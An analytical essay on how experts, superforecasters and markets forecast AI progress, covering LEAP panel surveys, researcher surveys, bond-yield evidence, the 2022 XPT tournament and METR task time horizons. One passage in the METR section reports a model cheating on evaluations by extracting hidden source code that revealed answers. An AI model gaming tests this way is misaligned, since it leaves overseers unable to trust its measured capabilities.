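The institute also defines AGI differently in a footnote to the same post, dating it to the year when a commercial system first outperforms the *best* humans at the great majority of non-physical tasks. This definition sets a higher human standard than the 90th percentile and leaves out cost.

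### Did the panel learn something or react to the news?

The eighth wave repeated a question from the first wave, held in summer 2025, about how much AI will matter by 2040. Panellists divided 100% probability among the levels of the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, Level 8 a technology of the century, such as electricity, and Level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Level 10 is on a par with the rise of humans. Each person's expected level is the average of the levels, weighted by the probabilities that person gave them.

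| Group | Summer 2025 | April–May 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A rise of 0.20 is equivalent to moving 20 percentage points of probability from Level 7 to Level 8, or 10 points from Level 7 to Level 9. The share of experts who considered "technology of the century" the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%. The most common answer among superforecasters had shifted from "technology of the decade" to "technology of the century" by 2026.

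The panel had good reason to revise upwards. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that, by the fourth wave, both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. People who find that they guessed too low should raise their other guesses too. The superforecasters' larger rise fits this explanation, since they had started well below the experts and had more to correct.

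But those nine months also brought many striking AI releases and announcements, which could have raised the same numbers by making a transformed world easier to imagine. In the second wave, panellists estimated the chance that AI would help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics. Those who gave high probabilities cited a remark from Google DeepMind about being close to a solution as strong evidence, while those who gave low probabilities did not. Experts can therefore disagree about whether the same news is evidence or publicity.

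The public's estimates changed little, which fits either account. This arguably counts against the idea that vivid releases pushed estimates up, since people without the expertise to discount those releases should have moved most. But many of them may never have heard of the releases that impressed the experts. Superforecasters may also have moved towards the experts because they had read the experts' earlier answers, which the institute publishes. That would be sensible, but it would make the two groups' agreement in 2026 weaker evidence than it appears.

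Individual answers were also noisy. About 15% of participants raised their expected level by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point, even though one point is the difference between credit cards and electricity. Among the roughly 260 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, that would be about 40 people going up and 29 going down, a difference that chance could easily produce. The averages use more of the data and are probably right about the direction. I would read them differently if the superforecasters had not changed their answers, since that group has a record of responding well to evidence.

 

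The impact question has only two readings so far, and more rounds would help to separate the explanations. A forecaster who responds properly to evidence can't predict the direction of her own next revision, because if she could, she would already have made it. A panel whose estimate jumps after a famous release and slips back in quiet months is overreacting to news, while one whose estimate climbs by a similar amount wave after wave is reacting too slowly. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) similarly argues that LEAP's repeated surveys of a consistent panel may help to tell real updating from noise.

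### AGI exists when the panel agrees that it does

LEAP asked for the probability that more than 50% of LEAP panellists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. A vote determines the answer, so panellists were forecasting other people's judgment as well as AI progress.

Nobody is likely to measure an AI system against 90th-percentile professionals in every office job, so forecasts that AI will reach that level may never be scored unless a vote settles the question. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes adding "intersubjective" measures to ordinary accuracy scores, to test how well people predict other forecasters' judgments on topics that are hard to score objectively.

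A panel vote also reintroduces the problem of limited experience. An economist can judge whether AI outperforms economists, but the definition covers every non-physical occupation, and she will have to judge most of the others from news and conversation. The panel may declare AGI too early because AI does the panellists' own kind of work well, or too late because each of them remembers a recent task it failed.

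The institute plans to run LEAP through 2028, but the median forecast concerns a vote in 2050, which will not take place unless somebody keeps the panel going.

### A share reported as a probability

Readers, and even the researchers, can easily misinterpret such a forecast, as an early LEAP question shows. The first wave described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress up to 2030. It then asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each description, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average expert answered 23% for rapid progress and 28% for slow progress. The institute's report at first wrongly described the 23% as the chance experts gave the rapid scenario.

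In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), Yarrow Bouchard criticised the question and compared it to an election forecast. A candidate predicted to win 55% of the vote may have an 80% or 90% chance of winning. The blogger titotal then worked through the arithmetic in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*.

A similar example shows how far apart the numbers can be. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If progress is rapid, she expects 90% of the panel to say so. If it isn't, she still expects 20% to choose "rapid", because some people are easily impressed.

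- Her probability of rapid progress is 23%.
- The average share she expects to vote "rapid" is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or 36%. This is her best answer if the institute scores squared errors, which it does.
- The share she thinks most likely is 20%, which would be her best answer if it scored absolute errors.

The same calculation also gives an expert's belief from her answer. If an expert with the same view of the panel answers 23%, she believes rapid progress has only about a 4% chance, since 0.04 × 90% + 0.96 × 20% is about 23%.

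Few people would do this sum in the middle of a long survey, and the question was three and a half pages long. At least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread it. Some panellists probably gave their own probability of rapid progress and others the share they expected, so the average mixes answers to different questions.

By early December 2025, the institute had changed the report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Ezra Karger, one of the researchers, defended the design with the example of Bob, a stubborn panellist who will call progress rapid whatever happens. Asking Bob what his peers will say still gets useful information from him, and the institute can reward him for accuracy. But titotal replies that one question can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. Someone who expects half the panel to vote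 "rapid" may think rapid progress has an even chance, or may think that the panellists vote at random. titotal would ask for the plain probability first and the scoreable questions after it, which seems right, since the plain probability is what most readers want to know. The institute's researchers also pointed out that this was one question in a long report whose main findings don't depend on it.

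Bouchard also complained that the slow scenario already described a great deal of progress and might pull every answer upwards. One of the report's authors replied that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. If people disagreed that much about the same AI systems in the same year, part of their disagreement about 2030 was about what AI could already do.

The 2026 AGI question is better because it asks for the probability that a majority of the panel will agree. The answer still combines a belief about AI with a belief about the panel, but over such a long period the effect is small. Someone who gives AGI a 70% chance this century, and expects a majority to recognise it 95% of the time if it arrives and to declare it wrongly 20% of the time if it doesn't, would answer 0.70 × 95% + 0.30 × 20%, or 72.5%. The effect on forecasts of the year is larger, since a panel could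 easily agree five years early or ten years late.

### Two wordings, 69 years apart

LEAP has hundreds of experts, while the largest survey of AI researchers had 2,778 respondents, all of whom had published at one of six leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues ran that survey in October 2023 and described the arrival of human-level AI in two ways (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2025).

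One group forecast "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. Another group forecast the "full automation of labor", the point at which machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. Both groups were to consider what was feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together. They have never been:

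| Year of survey | 50% chance for all tasks | 50% chance for all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason for the gap. They point out that only the question about tasks told people to assume science would continue without major disruption. People who forecast occupations had also just answered questions about truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and had named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Availability could explain a good part of the gap. Someone who has just pictured the hardest job to automate can easily think of something AI can't do, much as a survey question that mentions deflation reminds people that prices can fall. Dropping the earlier questions about jobs for a random half of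 the respondents would test this.

The answers also depended on how the question was asked. Some respondents received a probability, such as 50%, and estimated how many years it would take to reach it, while others received a number of years and estimated the probability. For the milestone about tasks, the first method put a 50% chance 17 years away and the second put it 34 years away.

The researchers also used personal experience to make a forecast. They asked people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own field had covered since they joined it. If a researcher with ten years in a field says that it has covered a third of the distance, the rest will take twenty more years at the same pace. The median answer implied 19 years, close to the 24 years that people gave when asked directly about all tasks and far below the 93 years for all occupations. People's experience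 of their own field may be a poor guide to other fields.

Respondents also compared the two halves of their careers: 60% said progress was faster in the second half, and 17% said it was faster in the first. Grace and colleagues think this suggests that AI progress has sped up, which it probably has. But people remember recent years better, so they would tend to give this answer even if the pace had been constant.

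### The 13-year jump

The forecast date for AI doing all tasks moved by one year between 2016 and 2022, then by 13 years between summer 2022 and October 2023, a period that included ChatGPT's release. This looks like a clear example of a vivid event influencing forecasts, especially as the dates for 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry, moved earlier by only one year on average.

The comparison is less damning when each shift is measured as a share of the time remaining. In 2022 the milestone for all tasks was forecast to be 38 years away, and a year later it was 24 years away, a cut of 37%. A specific task that people in 2022 expected in 2031 was nine years away. If its date moved to 2030, it was seven years away in 2023, a cut of 22%. The general forecast still moved proportionally more than the specific ones, but not thirteen times more. ChatGPT was memorable, but it was also real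 evidence about what AI could do.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* leaves open another possibility, that researchers habitually place AGI some 15 to 25 years away, whatever the date. The figures don't fit this well, because a fixed habit would have kept forecasts in that range throughout. Researchers' forecasts put the milestone 45 years away in 2016 and 38 years away in 2022, and entered the range only in 2023.

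Forecasts can depend as much on who answers as on when they answer. LEAP's experts replied two and a half years after Grace's respondents, and their milestone was easier, because it leaves out physical work and allows a cost of five times the human wage. Yet their unconditional median, about 2057, is ten years later than that of Grace's respondents. By contrast, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group made up roughly of junior AI professionals, half of whom expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Quoting any one of these dates as "what experts think" leaves out a spread of decades.

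### What interest rates should show

*Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argues that bond prices, which don't depend on how a survey words its questions, can serve as a forecast of AI. If investors expected AI to make the world vastly richer or to end it, real interest rates (rates after inflation) would be much higher than they are.

People who expect AI to make them far richer in twenty years have little reason to save now and some reason to borrow, while people who expect it to kill them have no reason to save. In either case fewer people want to lend, so borrowers must offer higher interest rates. Share prices are harder to interpret, because growth might raise them while the risk of extinction would lower them.

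Economists express the link with the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + g/σ

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the growth rate of consumption. The term *ρ* measures how much people prefer to consume now rather than later, and includes the risk of not being alive later. The term *σ* measures how willing people are to shift spending between years, and economists usually put it between 0.2 and 2.

With *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1, growth of 1% a year gives a real interest rate of 2%, which is close to normal. Growth of 30% a year, the minimum in Chow and colleagues' definition of transformative AI, gives a rate of 31%. With *σ* at 2, that rate would be 16%, still far above anything in modern experience. A 2% yearly risk of extinction adds about 2 percentage points to *ρ*, and so to the rate.

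Those figures assume that investors are certain. If they think transformative AI is merely possible, the effect on a long bond is much smaller. Take a 30-year bond, with growth of 1% in an ordinary future. In the other future, growth is 1% for twenty years and 30% for the last ten. Using the same values of *ρ* and *σ*, the bond's yield depends on the chance that investors give the second future:

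| Chance of ten years of 30% growth | Real yield on the 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.0% |
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 20% | 2.7% |
| 40% | 3.6% |
| 100% | 11.7% |

The yield rises slowly because the bond is worth almost nothing to people who have become that rich, and its price can't fall below zero. A 20% chance of the fast future lowers the bond's price by about 20%, which raises its annual yield over thirty years by only 0.7 percentage points.

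In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 31, 2026), Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the normal range. He concluded that markets don't share San Francisco's expectations about AI, at least not with much confidence. He also said that growth of 5% a year would be hard to detect in interest rates.

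That conclusion seems right for people who are nearly sure of explosive growth within twenty years. It applies much less to LEAP's experts, who gave AGI a 40% chance by 2050 and were not asked whether it would bring growth of 30%. If only half of the futures with AGI by 2050 had explosive growth, the table would give a yield of about 2.7%, roughly what bonds paid. The close match is a coincidence of the numbers chosen, but it shows that a rate of 2.75% can't rule out the panel's view.

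### Why the signal could fail

The original version of the argument, a forum post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, concluded from low interest rates that either transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years or the market is badly wrong. Markets can stay wrong for a long time if correcting them isn't profitable. An investor who is sure that AI will kill everyone in 2040 can profit from a bet on higher interest rates only if other investors adopt her view before then.

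Chow and colleagues discuss several ways in which the rule itself could break down. Uncertainty about growth makes people save more, and with uncertainty the rule becomes:

r = ρ + g/σ − Var/(2σ²)

Var is the variance of growth. Let *ρ* be 1% and *σ* be 0.5. If growth is certain to be 1%, the interest rate is 3%. If AI raises expected growth to 5% and the standard deviation of growth to 20 percentage points, the rate is 1 + 10 − 8, which is still 3%, even though investors now expect a very different future.

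People may also care mainly about how their consumption compares with everyone else's. In the extreme case, growth that lifted everyone equally would give no one a reason to save less. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that "economic growth" is not really one thing. Chow and colleagues grant a related point: if AI keeps inventing things worth buying, such as treatments that add years of healthy life, an extra dollar may stay valuable however rich people become, and they will keep saving. The last two objections apply only to growth, since fear of extinction would raise rates regardless.

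The remaining objection is that people may not be looking that far ahead. Chow and colleagues answer that only investors, not ordinary households, need to foresee the change. Their data, from inflation-linked bonds in several countries and forecasts covering 89 countries, suggest that real interest rates are higher when expected growth is higher. But the data cover ordinary changes in growth, so applying them to growth of 30% means extrapolating far beyond anything those countries experienced.

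Other factors also affect interest rates. Halperin attributes much of their rise since the pandemic to the fight against inflation, and thinks borrowing by technology companies to build data centres is probably raising them too. Yields on long-term bonds also include the risk premiums that complicate market forecasts of inflation.

### Bond yields around model releases

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines how rates change when news about AI arrives, rather than their level. The first version covered releases in 2023 and 2024. The July 2026 version covers 30 release dates from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025.

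For each release they followed the yields on US government bonds from 30 trading days before to 30 days after. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. The fall began 10 to 15 trading days before the release, perhaps because some outsiders had early access to the models. (MIT Sloan's summary of the paper says that bond prices fell. Yields fell, and a lower yield means a higher price.)

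Many other things moved bonds in those three years, so Andrews and Farboodi checked how often chance would produce such a pattern. In one test they replaced the release dates with random dates from the same year, 5,000 times. In another they kept the dates and shifted the bond yields forwards or backwards in time. They also split the releases by what happened on Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast future events. In 17 cases the median date for general AI moved earlier around the release, and in 13 it moved later. The table gives the probability of a result at least as extreme if releases had no effect on yields, after a correction for testing many bonds at once:

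| Releases | Test | 15 days either side | 30 days either side |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | Random dates | 0.039 | 0.132 |
| All 30 | Shifted yields | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 where the AGI date moved earlier | Random dates | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 17 where the AGI date moved earlier | Shifted yields | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 where the AGI date moved later | Random dates | 0.976 | 0.744 |

The shifted test leaves out releases after early July 2025 because it needs later data. The evidence for an effect is fairly good in the shorter window and weak in the longer one. The result stays statistically significant when any single release is dropped, but not when some combinations of two or three are.

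Surprisingly, yields fell, and they fell most when forecasters thought AGI had come closer. Under the Ramsey rule, faster progress towards transformative AI should raise yields, whether investors expect riches or extinction. In a simple model, the average release lowered either expected annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points or the yearly probability of an extreme outcome, such as extinction or an end to scarcity, by 0.098 points. Over 30 releases, the first figure would add up to about 1.5 points, which is most of a rich country's normal growth. Investors are unlikely to have become that pessimistic, so the model is probably missing something.

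Andrews and Farboodi discuss alternative explanations in which yields fall even though investors expect more growth. AI may shift wealth towards people who own shares, leaving less for the households whose saving sets the price of safe bonds. The gains may go to rich families who save most of what they earn. Or faster growth may improve the government's finances and make its debt safer. Andrews and Farboodi can't tell which explanation is right, and none of them explains why yields didn't rise when AGI seemed to move further away.

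The split also depends on human forecasters, whose predictions on Metaculus determine which releases count as good news. These forecasters and the bond traders read the same headlines in the same week, so a widely discussed release could have influenced both groups, whatever it showed about the pace of AI. The link between them therefore does not independently confirm that either group understood the news.

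The type of release also seems to matter. Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) found that long-term yields fell after releases of closed models but rose after releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. If investors cared only about how soon AGI arrives, we would not expect yields to move in opposite directions.

The natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed, has risen by about 1 percentage point in the United States since 2020, and many economists credit AI with part of that rise. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, added up the changes in four estimates of the natural rate over three-day windows around AI news. Each estimate fell, by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government budgets explained about a fifth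 of the rise, and Federal Reserve meetings explained none of it. Three days may be too short, since yields began to fall two or three weeks before a release, and beliefs about AI can also change on days when no laboratory releases anything. Even so, the rise in rates since 2020 is poor evidence that investors have come to expect transformative AI.

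## AI forecasts that can already be scored

Nobody can check a forecast of AGI against an outcome yet, but many narrower forecasts about AI have reached their target dates since 2022. They cover test scores, a mathematics competition, company revenues and the length of software tasks that AI can finish. Most were too low. One possible reason is salience, meaning that the forecasters may have given too much weight to the years of slower AI progress they had lived through, but some of the misses don't fit that explanation.

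### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, 169 people forecast developments in AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics in the Forecasting Research Institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, 80 were superforecasters and 89 were experts. The institute wanted to learn whether people with opposing views could persuade each other. Over four stages, it rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Forecasting closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

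The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had outcomes by mid-2025. Superforecasters were almost exactly as accurate as experts answering questions in their own field. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, about the distance from the 50th percentile to the 57th. A comparison group of educated members of the public did far worse, at about the 3rd percentile.

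The two groups' forecasts about AI were much further apart. These are the probabilities that each group gave to what actually happened:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
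| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The same general advance in language models lay behind all four results, so the table shows something closer to one large miss than to four. If the results had been unrelated, the chance of all four happening would have been about 1 in 32,000 based on the superforecasters' forecasts and about 1 in 500 based on the experts'. The Brier score hides much of this difference between the groups. On the Olympiad question, the experts score 0.84 and the superforecasters 0.95, both very poor, although the experts had given the result nearly four times the chance.

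Superforecasters and experts tied overall because superforecasters generally expected less change, which hurt them on AI and helped them on climate technology. Superforecasters predicted that hydrogen made with renewable electricity would cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts predicted $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had predicted 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Expecting little change usually makes forecasts more accurate, but not when a technology advances quickly.

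Individual forecasters failed to beat either of two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The institute says the rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. Taking the median of many people's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but it still did not beat the trend rule. On AI, the median could not remove an error that most participants shared.

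### Forecasters who expected fast progress

The people who answered the AI Digest's survey about 2025 had very different expectations. The AI Digest recruited the 421 respondents mostly through X and its newsletter, and Epoch AI reviewed their forecasts. Most were fairly new to the field, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that AI better than humans at every task would lead to extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction. If contact with AI raises forecasts, these people should have forecast too much progress.

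| Question | Value when people answered | Median forecast for 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems; a human expert scores 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competition tasks) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
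| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming computers or advancing technology as the top national problem | about 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

(Where there are two starting values, OpenAI announced a stronger model, o3, around the time of the survey.)

The median forecaster was almost exactly right on two benchmarks, too low on two and too high on SWE-bench. Forecasters had good reasons to expect a high SWE-bench score, because AI companies train specifically for that test and benchmark scores often rise quickly towards the maximum once they start climbing. Epoch AI is unsure why the best score stopped near 81%.

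Forecasts for Cybench, a test of hacking ability, were too low. Some respondents called the test hard without extrapolating from its past scores. Others made a reasoned prediction, which turned out to be wrong, that companies would avoid reporting high scores because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny.

The survey also covered the risk ratings that OpenAI gives its own models. The median forecaster put the chance of a higher rating at 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for model autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score for those forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 a forecaster would get by answering 50% each time. The question on persuasion can't be scored because OpenAI dropped that category in April 2025.

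The revenue miss is the largest, partly because respondents saw outdated data. The $4.7 billion figure they were shown used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, and the true total by the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was 3.4 times the figure shown, and the same multiple of $6.4 billion is about $21.8 billion. If people were multiplying the figure they saw, its being out of date explains about 40% of the miss. The rest is growth that almost nobody expected, since revenue grew 4.8-fold in a year.

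Salience best explains the answers about public concern. These respondents were worried about AI themselves, and they forecast that the share of Americans naming technology as the top national problem would be about three times what it actually was. People who talk about a danger every week will easily overestimate how much everyone else thinks about it.

### A Millennium Prize problem, 14 years early

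According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert surveyed in late summer 2025 gave a 60% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the chance above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. Only one of the seven problems had been solved at the time.

The outcome the panel was asked about took about a year to happen. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, Live Science reported that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* The proof passed a computer check and shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic,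 and OpenAI denies having seen that work. The dispute hardly affects the forecast, because the panel's question also counted substantial help from AI, and Buckmaster and Alpöge used AI heavily too.

The median forecast did fairly well when scored as a yes-or-no question. An answer of 60% earns a Brier score of 0.16, compared with 0.04 for 81% and 0.49 for 30%. But the score would have been the same if the solution had come in 2039, so it doesn't reflect how surprising the date was. If a panellist thought a solution equally likely in each year until one arrived, a 60% chance over fifteen years would imply about a 6% chance in the first year, an 81% chance about 10%, and a 30% chance about 2%. A panellist who expected AI to keep improving would have put more of the probability in later years and even less in the first.

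So the result should have surprised even the most optimistic quarter of the experts. But it is a single event, and events with a 6% chance do happen. The case that the panel was too cautious also depends on its other low forecasts, including those about METR's time horizons.

### How long a task can AI finish?

METR measures AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, researchers first time skilled people on more than a hundred software tasks. They then run an AI system six times on each task and fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human working time. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the curve gives an 80% chance of success, so a model with an 80% horizon of three hours should succeed four times out of five on tasks that take a human expert three hours. The model usually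 finishes them several times faster than the expert.

In LEAP's eighth wave, panellists also forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of 2026. When the survey opened in April, the longest was 1.5 hours. The median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted. That was already above the public's median and within half an hour of the other two. Stronger models have been released since, so all three medians are almost certainly too low.

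The median panellist's forecast of growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months implies a doubling about every seven months. That is close to the long-run pace. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, says that time horizons doubled slightly less than twice a year from 2019 to 2025. The recent pace was faster. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) puts it at a doubling every four months, which would take 1.5 hours in April to about 6.4 hours by the end of December.

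Some forecasts erred in the other direction. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI speeding up its own development and quickly surpassing people. A commenter in the discussion thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) read the scenario's chart as showing an 80% horizon of about 4 hours by the end of 2025. The thread gives the 80% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5 as 25 minutes in August 2025, and the best model's was 3 hours 6 minutes in May 2026. Even so, the horizon doubled about every three months over that period. The scenario's date was too early, but its forecast of accelerating progress was more accurate than the panel's forecast of steady progress.

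### What counts as the answer in December

METR's final figure for 2026 may not cleanly resolve the panel's April forecast. METR warned in May that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America, the update includes tasks that take people far longer, and more open-ended ones. A horizon measured on the new tasks is not quite what the panel forecast.

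Researchers' choices also affect the measured horizons. METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake in March lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its measured horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted such runs, and was far longer if cheating counted as success than if it counted as failure.

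A bigger disagreement is whether these tasks resemble real work. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares a horizon estimated from benchmark scores with data from inside OpenAI and Google on how AI performs on their own research tasks. For 1 September 2026 he estimates the benchmark horizon at 26.7 hours. That is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate for its own work and 177 times Google's, which implies horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes at the two companies. The panel's forecast of 3.4 hours was therefore about an eighth of the benchmark estimate but at least 17 times the company estimates. Naam acknowledges several objections, including that staff may give AI impossible tasks and that Anthropic may be far ahead of both companies. The panel was forecasting METR's benchmark, so that benchmark is the fair standard for scoring its forecast. But the two measures can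 differ by a factor of more than a hundred, which matters to anyone using the panel's forecasts to predict how much work AI will do.

### Three dates for an eight-hour task

LEAP's panellists also forecast when an AI model would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours. The median date was 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and 2037 for the public. Superforecasters expected the fastest progress, although they had been the most cautious group about AI in the 2022 tournament.

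Each group's answers to the two questions imply a pace. This table assumes that the eight-hour date means the middle of the year:

| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Implied doubling time in 2026 | Date for 8 hours | Implied doubling time after 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 7 months | 2028 | 15 months |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 7 months | 2030 | 34 months |
| Public | 3 hours | 8 months | 2037 | 89 months |

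Every group expected progress to slow sharply after 2026. Some of the expected slowdown may come from combining medians of separate questions, and a careful panellist might also have allowed for the chance that METR stops measuring. But the superforecasters' date is also about what someone would get by adding the same number of hours each year instead of doubling. Going from 1.5 to 3.5 hours in eight months is nearly 3 hours a year, so the remaining 4.5 hours would take about a year and a half, which gives mid-2028. The experts and the public expected even slower progress.

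Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings from the May figure of 3 hours 6 minutes. A model would reach it by late October 2026 if the figure doubled every four months, and by February 2027 if it doubled every seven. The public's date therefore looks about ten years too late.

The panel had one good reason to expect slower growth. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes are nearly equally hard for AI. Moving a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than moving it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A forecaster who knew this in early 2026 could reasonably have predicted that the rapid doublings of earlier years would not continue, but so far they have continued past 30 minutes.

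### Why the forecasts were too low

Memories of slow progress could explain why XPT participants underestimated AI progress, since they answered just before ChatGPT made AI vivid to the public. This explanation, the simplest one based on salience, fits LEAP badly, because its panellists had lived through more than three years of famous releases by spring 2026. If recent and striking events had dominated their judgment, they should have forecast too much progress, but they forecast too little. The forecasters in Epoch AI's review, most of whom followed AI closely, also underestimated revenue by half.

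Gradual learning from experience fits better. In Malmendier and Nagel's inflation model, people correct their beliefs slightly after each observation, so their forecasts lag for years when conditions change. A panel that averages seven years of progress will get a doubling time of about seven months, as LEAP's did, although the current doubling time is shorter. The model also predicts that newcomers, who have seen only fast progress, should forecast higher than veterans. The AI Digest's respondents were mostly newcomers and forecast benchmarks well. But they had also chosen to follow AI because they expected it to matter, and they forecast only one year ahead, while the XPT's participants forecast up to three.

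Unbiased forecasters can also miss a change of pace. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's estimate that AI capabilities at Anthropic have recently advanced about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. A forecaster who extended the earlier trend perfectly would therefore have predicted too little progress.

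Ajeya Cotra's forecast shows how hard it is to avoid underestimating AI progress. She came third of the 421 people in the AI Digest's survey and now works at METR. In January 2026 she noted that the long-run trend for the 50% horizon implied slightly under 20 hours by December. She raised her median to 24 hours in case the recent pace was faster, and gave an 80% chance that the horizon would be under about 40. Weeks later, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about 5 for the best model when she made her forecast. The estimate was very uncertain, ranging from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the model also solved 14 of the 19 tasks longer than 8 hours at least once. By March she expected more than 100 hours by the end of the year. She had good data and knew the risk of underestimating, so neither ignorance nor vivid memories explain her miss. But experience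 could have affected her judgment of how much weight to give seven years of slower doubling against one year of faster doubling.

Outdated data probably affected LEAP's forecasts as well. Panellists forecasting how much US working time would involve generative AI by 2030 saw a baseline of 2%, and the median expert answered 18%. A later version of the study behind that baseline gave a range of 1.6% to 6.6%, and LEAP now uses the midpoint, 4.1%. If the experts were forecasting a ninefold increase, the newer baseline would have led them to about 37%.

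Caution, meaning a general preference for predicting small changes, fits the superforecasters in the XPT particularly well, because they expected less change than the experts did in climate technology as well as in AI. But both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, so caution can't fully explain their forecasts. Perhaps falling solar prices were the vivid example that influenced the climate forecasts, though nobody has tested that.

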